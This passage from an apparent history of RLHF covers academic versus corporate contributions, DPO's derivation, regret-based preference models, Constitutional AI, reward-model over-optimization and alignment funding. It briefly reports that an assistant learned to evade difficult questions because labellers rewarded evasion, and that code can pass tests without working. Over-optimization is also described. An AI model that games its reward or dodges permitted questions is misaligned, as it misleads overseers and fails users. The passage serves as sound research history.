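Companies also acquire knowledge by hiring people, and the clearest example in RLHF's history is John Schulman's move from Berkeley to OpenAI. Schulman developed TRPO for a doctorate in Abbeel's robot-learning group, which received public money, and then co-founded OpenAI. On the TalkRL podcast, Schulman recalled turning to human feedback only after OpenAI had trained GPT-3, when making language models useful looked like the next frontier. Schulman worked on the reinforcement learning software and some details of training for InstructGPT, but did not claim to be a core contributor. Publicly funded robotics therefore gave OpenAI an optimiser and someone who knew how to run it, but the idea of learning from human preferences arrived separately.

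The people who brought that idea to OpenAI had mostly trained in other fields. Christiano earned his doctorate in Berkeley's theory group, according to *Paul Christiano*, a biography published by METR, an AI evaluation organization he used to advise. Leike and Legg studied the theory of intelligent agents under Marcus Hutter, and Amodei's doctorate was in biophysics. The publicly funded groups in Paris, Oregon and Austin had done much of the early work on learning from human judgements, but none of their members co-wrote the 2017 paper or the InstructGPT paper.

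Those researchers mostly stayed in academia. In the talk *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback*, Akrour (2024) described finishing a doctorate in 2014, spending more than six years at Darmstadt, where Daniel's group had worked on the same problem, and then joining Inria in Lille. Knox went to MIT, worked in industry and later returned to Austin. The research on preferences therefore seems to have reached OpenAI through published papers, so the main evidence of its influence is the 2017 paper's acknowledgment of that work.

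After 2017, the method passed from colleague to colleague within OpenAI. Christiano and Leike co-wrote both the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper, and four co-authors of the 2020 summarization paper also worked on InstructGPT. One of them, Ryan Lowe, led the effort to put the method into OpenAI's products. He came from McGill University, where he had co-written a 2017 paper on predicting the scores people would give a chatbot's replies. Such a predictor is similar to a reward model, and it came from language research.

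### Recollections from OpenAI and DeepMind

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two months after the release of ChatGPT, Christiano (2023) defended his part in developing the method. He recalled that before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. He had first written about the approach in 2015. When he joined OpenAI full-time in 2017, he considered using a program to simulate the human feedback, as most of the academic experiments on preferences had done. Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that feedback from real people would be more compelling.

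Christiano was answering critics who thought RLHF had done harm by making AI more profitable and so hastening the development of dangerous systems. He therefore had a reason to argue that others would have developed RLHF anyway, since that would reduce his responsibility for any harm. But his memory of widespread scepticism makes the early work look more important.

Nobody can check those conversations, but the 2017 paper offers some support. Christiano and colleagues wrote that using human feedback directly as the reward was "prohibitively expensive" for deep reinforcement learning, and that the amount of feedback needed had to fall by several orders of magnitude.

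The companies announced the method before anyone knew how valuable it would become. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI acknowledged that others had explored machine learning with human feedback. It put a separate link on each of the words "have been explored before", but named none of the researchers and presented scale as its own advance. DeepMind's announcement, *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), mentions no earlier research on learning from human feedback. Both posts were publicity for a general audience, and the paper they promoted did name the academics, so the omissions are weak evidence of what the authors knew.

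### Recollections from universities

In a 2023 interview for Sony AI's *Sights on AI*, Peter Stone said that RLHF was not as new as it seemed. Stone called Knox, a former student, "arguably one of the first to pioneer in the area", and dated Knox's first paper to 2008. Stone had an interest in that claim as Knox's co-author on TAMER, but made it carefully. A more self-serving account could have started with the Cobot paper, which Stone had co-written at a company, AT&T Labs, eight years before TAMER.

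Descriptions of Knox's work vary with the audience. In *Brad Knox*, a profile on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, Knox writes that his dissertation "pioneered" the RLHF approach. The biography for his Stanford talk, *Building RLHF around psychological models of human preference*, describes the dissertation as early work on "human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning". The broader term fits better, because TAMER learned from numerical rewards rather than comparisons.

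Knox now works on alignment. *Cross-Cutting Edge* (Wolman 2025) reports that he has a grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving and co-leads an institute that brings academics together with the AI safety movement. A reputation as an originator of RLHF could help him with both. Knox also had public support beyond the grants named in the first TAMER paper. His UT Austin page, *Brad Knox*, lists an NSF graduate fellowship for 2008 to 2011.

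Akrour gave a more technical account in the 2024 talk, treating RLHF as another name for preference-based reinforcement learning, used mostly for language models. Akrour credited the 2017 experiment with a large study of non-expert users, but listed the "concessions" made to get it working with deep networks. The agent no longer generated behaviour specifically to learn from the person's answer, and disagreement among three reward models served as a rough measure of uncertainty. Akrour estimated that deep methods need at least 500 judgements, orders of magnitude more than older methods that chose their questions actively.

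Akrour has a professional interest in that comparison, because his early work mainly aimed to ask fewer questions. The comparison also matters for his current project, which applies preference learning to advice on growing crops and is funded by the French National Research Agency. Five hundred questions would probably be too many for that task.

Survey writers can have a stake too. In their survey, Kaufmann and colleagues describe RLHF as building on preference-based reinforcement learning, a field that one of them, Eyke Hüllermeier, helped to create. These academics claim only to have worked on RLHF early, which publication dates can confirm, and none claims that it would not exist without their work.

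### What the 2017 team could have done without

One argument that the academic research was necessary is that the 2017 team worked on a problem academic researchers had already posed, which was how to teach behaviour that a person can recognize but cannot demonstrate or score. But Christiano came to the problem by a different route. By 2015, he thought the simplest plausible strategies for aligning AI involved having people evaluate a system's actions and training it to produce the ones they rated highly. He would probably have worked on this problem even without the earlier research on teaching robot swarms.

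The 2017 team took a more specific idea from Wilson's group, and acknowledged the source: having people compare short clips, which let the team collect many comparisons quickly. But the team also tried asking people to compare single moments. Clips took almost as little time to judge and were significantly more helpful, so the team could have discovered the format for itself by running this test.

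The academic papers had also shown that a robot could learn from a few dozen judgements or fewer. This result should have mattered most to researchers who thought human feedback was too expensive, but by Christiano's account most researchers still thought so more than five years after Akrour's first paper. They may not have read the robotics papers, or they may have doubted that results from mazes and pole-balancing would carry over to deep networks. Such doubts would have been partly justified, since the deep-network version needed hundreds or thousands of comparisons. The earlier results might still have encouraged the few people willing to try, but Christiano's essay doesn't mention those results.

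Akrour's list of concessions, though meant as criticism of the 2017 system, also weakens the case that the academic work was necessary. Choosing informative questions was among the most sophisticated parts of that work, and the 2017 team used only a crude version of it. The team kept the basic idea of learning a reward from comparisons, which would have been much easier to reinvent than the methods it left out.

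Even the optimiser was replaceable in 2017. The team wrote that any suitable reinforcement learning algorithm would do, and for the Atari games it used advantage actor-critic, from a paper led by DeepMind, instead of TRPO. TRPO mattered more later, as the forerunner of PPO.

### Other routes to the same method

A company could have learned to turn comparisons into scores without reading any robotics research. Christiano and colleagues linked their formula to Bradley and Terry, to psychologists' models of choice and to chess ratings. In 2005, a team led by Chris Burges at Microsoft Research published RankNet, a neural network that learned to order search results from pairs. It used the same formula and measure of error as a modern reward model. Researchers on robot learning also drew on search ranking. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues,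 2024) describes several early preference-based methods as using "learning to rank" to model what people want.

Search engines rank existing pages, so RankNet had no policy to train. Designers of spoken dialogue systems, however, were already training policies with reinforcement learning. In 2016, Pei-Hao Su and co-authors at the University of Cambridge trained a dialogue policy together with a reward model, which learned from users' reports of whether a conversation had succeeded. The system asked for a report only when the reward model's prediction was uncertain. It did not learn from comparisons, and it used far simpler language than a modern chatbot, but it combined a learned reward, reinforcement learning and selective requests for feedback a year before the 2017 experiment.

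Translation researchers were developing similar methods. In 2018, in work led from Heidelberg University, Julia Kreutzer and co-authors trained a reward model on people's ratings of 800 translations and used it to improve a translation system through reinforcement learning. They found ratings on a five-point scale easier to learn from than comparisons, contrary to the usual argument for comparisons. Their study is weaker evidence of independent discovery than the Cambridge system, because it came out after the 2017 experiment.

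These examples are strong evidence against the claim that RLHF needed robotics, but much weaker evidence that it didn't need universities, since Su and Kreutzer were also university researchers.

OpenAI's main obstacle to using the method for language in 2017 was the lack of a good enough model. In the middle of that year, Christiano and his colleague Alec Radford built a prototype using LSTMs, an older type of neural network, but it did not look promising enough to scale up. Although OpenAI already had the method and people who understood it, the first successful version for language came only in 2019, with GPT-2. Christiano had hoped to finish it in the first half of 2018.

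Better models made feedback useful, but feedback was still needed, since the small summarization model that Stiennon and colleagues trained on it outperformed a much larger one trained only to imitate.

### Later, or never

The dates suggest that RLHF's timing depended more on the tools than on the idea. Preference-based reinforcement learning had existed since 2011, while TRPO appeared in 2015 and advantage actor-critic in 2016, and the 2017 experiment followed within about a year. But Christiano's team published less than six months after he joined OpenAI full-time, which could mean that the idea was simple enough to implement quickly, or that academics had already worked out much of the design in earlier papers.

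Christiano wrote in the comments on his essay that RLHF "was definitely going to be done sooner or later". He meant OpenAI's contribution, not the universities', but the same reasoning applies to both. A critic objected that by the time ChatGPT came out, no other laboratory focused on AI capabilities had built its own RLHF system, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people.

DeepMind is a partial counterexample. It described Sparrow, a chatbot trained on human judgements, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. But DeepMind had co-run the 2017 experiment, and Geoffrey Irving, who started OpenAI's larger team on fine-tuning language models, had since moved to DeepMind. So none of the three companies provides good evidence that RLHF would have emerged independently.

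Companies might also have used a simpler substitute for RLHF. According to participants in the same discussion, OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate the outputs that reviewers had rated highest, and trained the next model, text-davinci-003, with a reward model and PPO. Christiano thought the second was only modestly better. The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had apparently not been trained with RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". Others blamed poor training data. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, since the two OpenAI models may also have differed in their earlier training. If Christiano is right, a company without RLHF could have got much of the benefit by training a model to imitate the answers people rated highest.

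RLHF would therefore very likely have appeared even without the robotics papers on preferences, though plausibly a few months to two years later. Part of that delay might have made no difference to chatbots, because OpenAI had to wait for better language models anyway.

The answer changes if we remove more than the robotics papers. Without publicly funded reinforcement learning research, OpenAI would have lacked TRPO and Schulman's training at Berkeley, and probably PPO. Lambert and colleagues trace the optimization methods behind RLHF further back, to control theory in the 1950s and 1960s. Nobody can credibly say when RLHF would have appeared without all of that research.

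Even estimates of the effects of much smaller changes vary widely. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one participant thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen weeks.

OpenAI's dated notes and drafts from early 2017 could narrow the range by showing when the team found the earlier academic work. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their approach "closely follows" Wilson's, which could mean that they started from that paper or that they noticed the similarity later. If the team read the academic papers before designing its system, doing so probably saved time. If it found them while writing up the results, it had largely reinvented the method.

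Records from other companies would help show whether RLHF was coming anyway. A laboratory with no ties to OpenAI that had begun training language models on human comparisons before 2019 would be strong evidence that it was. If companies had instead rejected proposals to train on human feedback before 2017 because it seemed too expensive, a published demonstration that it was affordable could have made a large difference, and historians would need to find out why the academic demonstrations had not been enough.

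## What universities and companies have contributed since the method reached language models

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, six researchers at Stanford University found a way to do preference-based fine-tuning without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the usual RLHF objective, with its penalty for moving away from a reference model. The best possible policy for that objective is

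$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities of all the answers to prompt $x$ add up to 1. Nobody can calculate $Z(x)$ exactly, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

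The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores. Both answers in a comparison respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z(x)$, and the troublesome term cancels. The error that remains depends only on probabilities that the language models themselves supply:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

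Here $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred, $y_l$ is the other one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$.

Suppose training has made the preferred answer three times as likely as it was under the reference model, and the other answer a third as likely. With $\beta = 1$, the formula predicts that people will choose the preferred answer 90% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change gives only 55%, so the model has to move further from the reference to fit the same choices. $\beta$ therefore still controls how far the model drifts, even though the explicit penalty is gone.

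In the last stage of standard RLHF, the model has to keep generating new answers for the reward model to score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only a fixed dataset of comparisons, so training works much like ordinary supervised learning. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the step is larger when the model ranks the two in the wrong order.

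On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO. When people compared the two models' summaries directly, they chose DPO's 58% of the time. The dialogue experiments were a weaker comparison with PPO, because Rafailov and colleagues could not get a public PPO model to outperform a language model with no fine-tuning. As a stand-in for PPO, they used the best of 128 sampled answers, and DPO did about as well. None of their models had more than about 6 billion parameters, but larger developers soon adopted the method, including Meta, which used DPO to train its Llama 3 models in 2024.

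### What DPO drew on, and who paid

Rafailov and colleagues credit the formula for the best policy to four earlier papers. The oldest, a 2007 paper by Jan Peters and Stefan Schaal on controlling a robot's movements, describes updating the robot's policy by regression, giving more weight to attempts that earned more reward. Peters later worked with Daniel on learning rewards from human ratings.

The paper's contribution statement shows that this citation reflects a real influence. Archit Sharma started the team's discussion of weighted regression as an alternative to PPO and wrote the first analysis connecting it to DPO, and Rafailov derived the final objective. Two of the three senior authors had also worked on teaching agents. Chelsea Finn had helped create Meta-World, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks, and Stefano Ermon had co-written the 2016 imitation paper that Askell and colleagues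 cite. DPO came from language research as well as robot learning. The third senior author, Christopher Manning, is a language researcher, and two of the four papers credited with the formula are about fine-tuning language models.

Wilson's group had already learned a policy from comparisons without a reward model in 2012. Rafailov and colleagues do not cite that paper, so its similarity to DPO is not evidence of influence. In the same month that DPO was released, Joey Hejna and Dorsa Sadigh, also at Stanford, released another way for agents to learn from preferences without a reward function. Even without DPO, someone would probably have found such a method for language models fairly soon.

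The Office of Naval Research, which had also supported Wilson's work and TRPO, partly funded the DPO research. The acknowledgment gives a grant number but no purpose or amount. It also lists a Stanford seed grant for generative AI in education, a graduate fellowship and computing from a Stanford centre. It does not list companies' in-kind contributions, but the experiments used OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, 170,000 dialogues that Anthropic had released, and GPT-4 as a judge. Without the two datasets, the team would have had to hire labellers before it could test the idea on realistic tasks.

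### Whether people add up rewards

DPO keeps the Bradley-Terry model's assumption that a hidden score explains each choice. Most researchers take the score for a clip of behaviour to be its total reward. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues doubted that people judge clips this way.

In one example task, the agent loses one point per step until it reaches a goal. Two clips each start five steps from the goal and last two steps. The agent walks towards the goal in the first clip and away from it in the second. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either clip, although almost anyone would prefer the first.

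Knox and colleagues proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far the agent fell short of the best it could have done. When actions have predictable results,

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \left(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\right)$$

where $V^*$ is the total reward still available from a state to an agent that behaves perfectly. The first agent ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, and its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With regret in place of total reward, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. The idea is close to that of MacGlashan and colleagues, who thought people compared an action with the learner's usual behaviour. Regret compares it with the best possible behaviour.

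Knox and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to see which model fitted real choices. They taught participants to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Most moves lost a point or two, reaching the destination earned 50 points, and hitting a sheep lost 50. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After dropping people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

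| Model of the person | Average prediction error | Equivalent probability given to the person's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.69 | 50% |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret model predicted people better, but neither model predicted them well. Reward functions learned from small samples led to near-perfect driving more often under the regret model, while both models achieved it with large samples. The regret model also takes more computation, because the algorithm has to estimate the best possible behaviour under a reward it is still learning.

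Under the total-reward model, comparisons between clips of equal length also cannot reveal some errors in the reward, however many are collected. If two points are added to every step of the task above, each step earns a point instead of losing one, and the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. The model's predictions for any two clips of equal length don't change, because both totals rise by the same amount. Knox and Stone had found the same problem, known as the positive circuits problem, in rewards that people gave directly.

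Public and private money are hard to separate here. The acknowledgment lists NSF, DARPA, Bosch and three branches of the US military as sponsors of the two university laboratories involved. Some authors also held posts at Bosch, Google or Sony.

People can judge by regret only if they have the best possible behaviour in mind, but they may instead be thinking about what this particular agent can manage. For example, whether a risky short cut is a good choice depends on whether the agent can finish it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences.

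In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's preferences fit the formula rather than the reverse. Showing participants each clip's regret or total reward worked, as did teaching them to calculate either measure. But when participants moved to a new game with different rewards, only those trained on total reward still followed the model they had been taught. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had tired the others.

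Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues explain why this debate has had little effect on language models so far. When a person compares two complete answers to one prompt, each answer counts as a single action, so the two models of preference make the same predictions. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), an earlier study from the same group, examines what goes wrong when an algorithm assumes people judge by total reward but they actually judge by regret. The distinction should matter more when people compare long conversations or agents that take many steps.

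### From language models back to robots

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, combined regret with a substitution like the one in DPO. Under the maximum-entropy approach that Ziebart had developed for predicting people's behaviour, an action's advantage over the best policy's usual behaviour equals $\alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$, where $\alpha$ is a constant. Summing these advantages over a clip gives its regret with the sign reversed. The probability that someone prefers clip 1 is therefore

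$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}, \qquad S_i = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a^i_t \mid s^i_t)$$

A clip scores highly if the policy would probably have taken the actions it shows. Training adjusts the policy until these scores account for people's choices between clips, without using a reward model. DPO is the special case in which each clip is a single action and the two clips being compared start from the same state. Hejna and colleagues say explicitly that they drew on Ziebart's work in robot learning.

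They tested the method on six simulated robot-arm tasks, such as opening a drawer. Learning from camera images, it trained in 10.2 hours with 2.1 million parameters, while a competing method that first learned a reward took 16.5 hours and used 9.6 million. Their method was more successful on four of the six tasks when each clip appeared in many comparisons, and the two were about equal on most tasks when comparisons were sparse.

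A program made these comparisons by judging regret, the same criterion the learner assumed. Wilson's 2012 experiments had the same weakness. When people supplied 100 or 500 preferences instead, the results were mixed, with a clear win on one of four datasets and a clear loss on another.

The funding included seven NSF awards and support from DARPA, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force, Ford and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that none of the earlier robotics papers named. Ideas were now also passing from language-model research to robotics. Rafailov, who had derived DPO for language models, proposed the link between advantages and probabilities that made the robot version work. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) has since built on the method in research on safe behaviour.

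### Judgements written by a model

Companies meanwhile tried to reduce their dependence on human labels. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained an assistant to avoid harmful answers. People supplied a short list of written principles, the "constitution", instead of labeling which answers were harmful.

The process starts with a model that RLHF has already made helpful but not harmless. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, for example, the model suggests an app. The software then prompts it to identify what is harmful in its answer and rewrite the answer. The revised answer explains that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy. Each round of revision uses a principle drawn at random. After several rounds, the developers train a fresh copy of the language model to imitate the final answers.

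In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful request, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices train a reward model, and reinforcement learning proceeds as usual. Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm. It was also less evasive than that earlier assistant, which had learned to dodge difficult questions because labellers had rewarded evasion.

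Bai and colleagues still used human comparisons to teach helpfulness, and combined these with the model's judgements of harm in a single reward model. They chose the principles themselves, in what they called a "fairly ad hoc" way, and said a wider group should do so in future. The method moves human influence from thousands of separate choices, which are hard to summarize, to a page of text that people can read and criticize.

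A university group could have written such a list, but in 2022 it would not have had a model able to apply it. Anthropic had models of up to 52 billion parameters, and the larger ones were markedly better at judging harm. It also had many human comparisons, and crowdworkers to check the result.

### Measuring over-optimization

Stiennon and colleagues had shown that optimizing a summarization model too hard against its reward model made the summaries worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judges would have cost too much even for the company, so they used a program as the judge, as most of the early robotics experiments had done. This judge was a reward model from InstructGPT with 6 billion parameters. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against those while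 tracking the score from the large one.

Let $d$ be the square root of $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the measure of how far the policy has moved. When the system picks the best of $n$ sampled answers, the true score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and with reinforcement learning it follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in DPO. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, the first curve peaks at a distance of 2.5, where the score is 1.25. At a distance of 5, the gain is back to zero, though the small reward model's score may still be rising. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

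Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Akrour's robots had learned from a few dozen judgements, but their tasks needed far simpler utilities. Gao and colleagues also found that the penalty for drifting did no more than stopping training early, though they warned that this might depend on their settings.

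Although the idea needed no special equipment, the experiment relied on OpenAI's language models, its InstructGPT demonstrations and a reward model trained on its contractors' choices. Others could take up the question once comparable models and data were available outside the company. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues found that models trained with DPO and similar methods also get worse when they move too far from the starting model, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. Gao's second formula fitted the decline well when GPT-4's verdicts were used in place of the true score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the effect depends on the amount of preference data, a question Gao and colleagues had left open.

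### Rewards that a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as running code against tests. In a sense this returns to the approach used when PPO was developed on robot simulations and Atari games, where programmers wrote the reward.

Automatic checks avoid the errors of a learned reward model, but they can still reward the wrong thing, since code may pass the tests without doing what it should. They also don't measure whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is reasonable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used automatic checks for mathematics and code to train R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness.

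The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, gave training with automatic checks its current name in 2024, when it released Tülu 3, a family of models trained with DPO and then with this method. Universities can program these checks as well as anyone, and they don't have to pay labellers. The main expense is having a capable model make many long attempts at each problem.

### How much still rests on human comparisons

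Model-written judgements and automatic checks now do part of the work that human labellers did for InstructGPT, but companies publish too little about their data for outsiders to calculate how much. Much current research is still based on comparisons. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reviews a family of methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers. These methods work the same way whether a person or a model chooses the better answer, so their popularity alone doesn't show how many people are still involved.

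When people do choose, their answers reflect their judgement less directly than early work assumed. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point to studies in which annotators overrode their own judgement because they knew a system would learn from their answers. They argue that collecting preferences should be treated as survey design, in which the wording of the question affects the answer. Thomaz had reached a similar view in 2006, after watching people use a reward signal to give a robot advice.

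### Teaching robots now

Robotics has adopted the language-model recipe of training one large model on a great deal of data and then fine-tuning it. Bıyık's *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* describes general-purpose robot models such as Octo, which learned from hundreds of thousands of demonstrations. To adapt one to a new task, researchers usually collect hundreds more demonstrations, mostly by having an expert steer the robot by remote control. In 2025, robots were still trained mainly by imitation, as language models had been before RLHF.

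Bıyık's group at the University of Southern California wants people without technical training to do the adapting. It has kept developing ways to choose which questions to ask, a part of the academic work that language-model developers mostly dropped. One of its methods selects the pair of behaviours whose comparison should reveal most about the person's reward function, and it needed about a tenth as much data as the methods it replaced. Needing less data matters to someone wearing a powered exoskeleton, who has to walk in each gait before judging it.

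The group also borrows from language models. Its ReWiND system learns a reward model that takes a video of a robot and an instruction such as "pick up the cup", and estimates how far the task has progressed. Failures are scarce in demonstration data, so the researchers create them by playing part of a successful video backwards, which looks like a robot putting down the cup it was about to lift. The reward model builds on existing image and text models, so it needs only a handful of demonstrations per task. The robot can then practise a new task from a written description alone.

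In another project, people correct the robot in ordinary language. They watch one attempt instead of two, and their comment also shows which aspect of the attempt they care about. Bıyık reports that this took almost half as long as learning from comparisons.

Baraka and colleagues are wary of the borrowing. They warn that the search for a general-purpose robot trained on massive datasets could push aside research in which the person and the robot respond to each other during learning. Their definition of such learning requires the robot's behaviour to influence what the teacher does next. Training a robot on stored demonstrations does not meet this definition, and neither does training a language model on a fixed set of comparisons.

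### Whether the division of labour has changed

Universities and companies no longer divide the work as they did up to 2017, with universities working out methods on small problems and companies later making them work on large ones. DPO came from a university, already worked on language models, and reached a major company's products within about a year, whereas preference learning had taken six years to get from Akrour's swarm robots to the 2017 experiment. Companies have produced new ideas, such as Constitutional AI, as well as larger systems. They have also done the kind of careful measurement that people usually expect from universities, as in Gao's study.

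The biggest change is that university researchers have come to depend on companies. Akrour's group needed a simulator and some small robots. The DPO team needed comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had paid for, along with public tools from a third company, and its case would have been much weaker if the first two had kept their data private. Academic groups still do more of the research on how people form the judgements that all these methods learn from, which requires only a simple game and fifty participants.

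## What public funders pay for now, and what the history implies

Governments, like universities, have begun to rely on AI companies to support alignment research. In February 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests and studies advanced AI, announced the first grants from a fund called the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the fund's £27 million, according to the UK government.

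The Alignment Project is also new in its purpose, which is to fund alignment research. The EU's Symbrion swarm project and DARPA's Bootstrap Learning supported early work on human feedback while pursuing other aims.

### Programmes for alignment and AI safety

AISI launched the fund in July 2025, offering up to £1 million per project and £5 million of cloud computing from Amazon. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. In Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025), he called alignment one of the "most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time".

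Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries submitted more than 800 applications. AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants, so about one applicant in 13 succeeded. The average grant was about £450,000. Under The Alignment Project's *Our priority research areas*, a proposal must address either how to stop an AI system from doing something dangerous even if it tries to, or how to build systems that don't try, which is the aim of RLHF.

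The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, also runs *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme lasting from mid-2024 to the end of 2027. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in critical settings under mathematical guarantees of safety. It now mainly funds tools that help AI agents write software together with a proof that the software is correct, with cybersecurity as the first application. It also funds a smaller strand of research on how people who disagree about acceptable risks can settle on the specifications that a system must meet.

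In the United States, NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* call (2023, now archived) invited proposals on the safety of systems that learn, with deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards with two philanthropic partners, Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the programme.

Two of the first awards went to the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Mallon, 2023, *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*). A safety programme was now funding roboticists, after earlier robotics grants had paid for methods that were later used in AI safety.

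DARPA and the EU, which supported much of the early work on robot learning, still fund related research. In 2022 DARPA started a programme called In the Moment to study whether an algorithm's decisions match those of trusted people when there is no agreed right answer, as in battlefield triage. This is close to the problem RLHF addresses. The EU's current research programme, Horizon Europe, has a budget of more than €90 billion for all fields from 2021 to 2027, and supports AI and robotics through a partnership with industry.

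### The budgets around them

The alignment and safety programmes are small compared with the same governments' overall AI spending. NSF reported spending about $636 million on AI in the 2024 fiscal year, so the $10.9 million for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems was equal to less than 2% of that year's total. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to a government release republished by UKPOL.

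| Programme or budget | Amount | Dates | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (NSF and philanthropic partners) | $10.9 million in announced awards | Calls closed in 2023 and 2024 | Safety of systems that learn |
| Alignment Project (AISI and partners) | £27 million | First grants in February 2026 | Preventing harmful actions by AI systems |
| Safeguarded AI (ARIA) | £59 million | 2024 to 2027 | Mathematical proof that software and control systems are safe |
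| AI research of all kinds (NSF) | $636 million | Fiscal year 2024 | Includes AI institutes and shared computing |
| AI research of all kinds (UKRI) | £1.6 billion | 2026 to 2030 | Includes mathematics, computing and engineering |

The rows of the table overlap. UKRI and ARIA are both partners in the Alignment Project, so adding up the British figures might count some money twice. A count of safety programmes would also miss relevant research that isn't labelled as alignment work, such as Knox's 2022 study of how people judge clips of behaviour, which had NSF support.

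Spending on robotics is even harder to isolate. The contents of NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) list AI and quantum information science under their own headings, but not robotics. Research on human-robot interaction draws on computing, engineering and social science. NSF has a separate directorate for each, and all three directorates have lost funding. In *IMHO*, Widder (2026), a long-standing advocate for the agency, calculates that NSF's main research account was $7.2 billion in both 2024 and 2026, but that its six traditional research directorates lost a combined 16%. Engineering fell by 17% and social science by 40%. Much of the money moved to a newer directorate for technology and partnerships, which by law gives a large share of its budget to small businesses.

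Congress has protected NSF's total budget better than its individual parts. The White House proposed cutting the 2026 budget by more than half, but Congress provided $8.75 billion, a 3% cut, according to the AAU, an association of research universities. For 2027, the White House asked for a 54% cut, according to APS News' *Science Policy News from AIP* (2026). House appropriators backed a 20% cut, while Senate appropriators backed a small increase, to $8.8 billion. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) gives December 11, 2026 as the deadline for a decision.

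Money that Congress approves does not always reach researchers. Political Wire's *Trump Diverted $1.4 Billion in Science Funds* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that NSF withheld $1.4 billion over the previous year, about a fifth of its main research budget. AIMBE (2026), an association of medical and biological engineers, counted 8,377 NSF grants in the 2025 fiscal year, down 21%.

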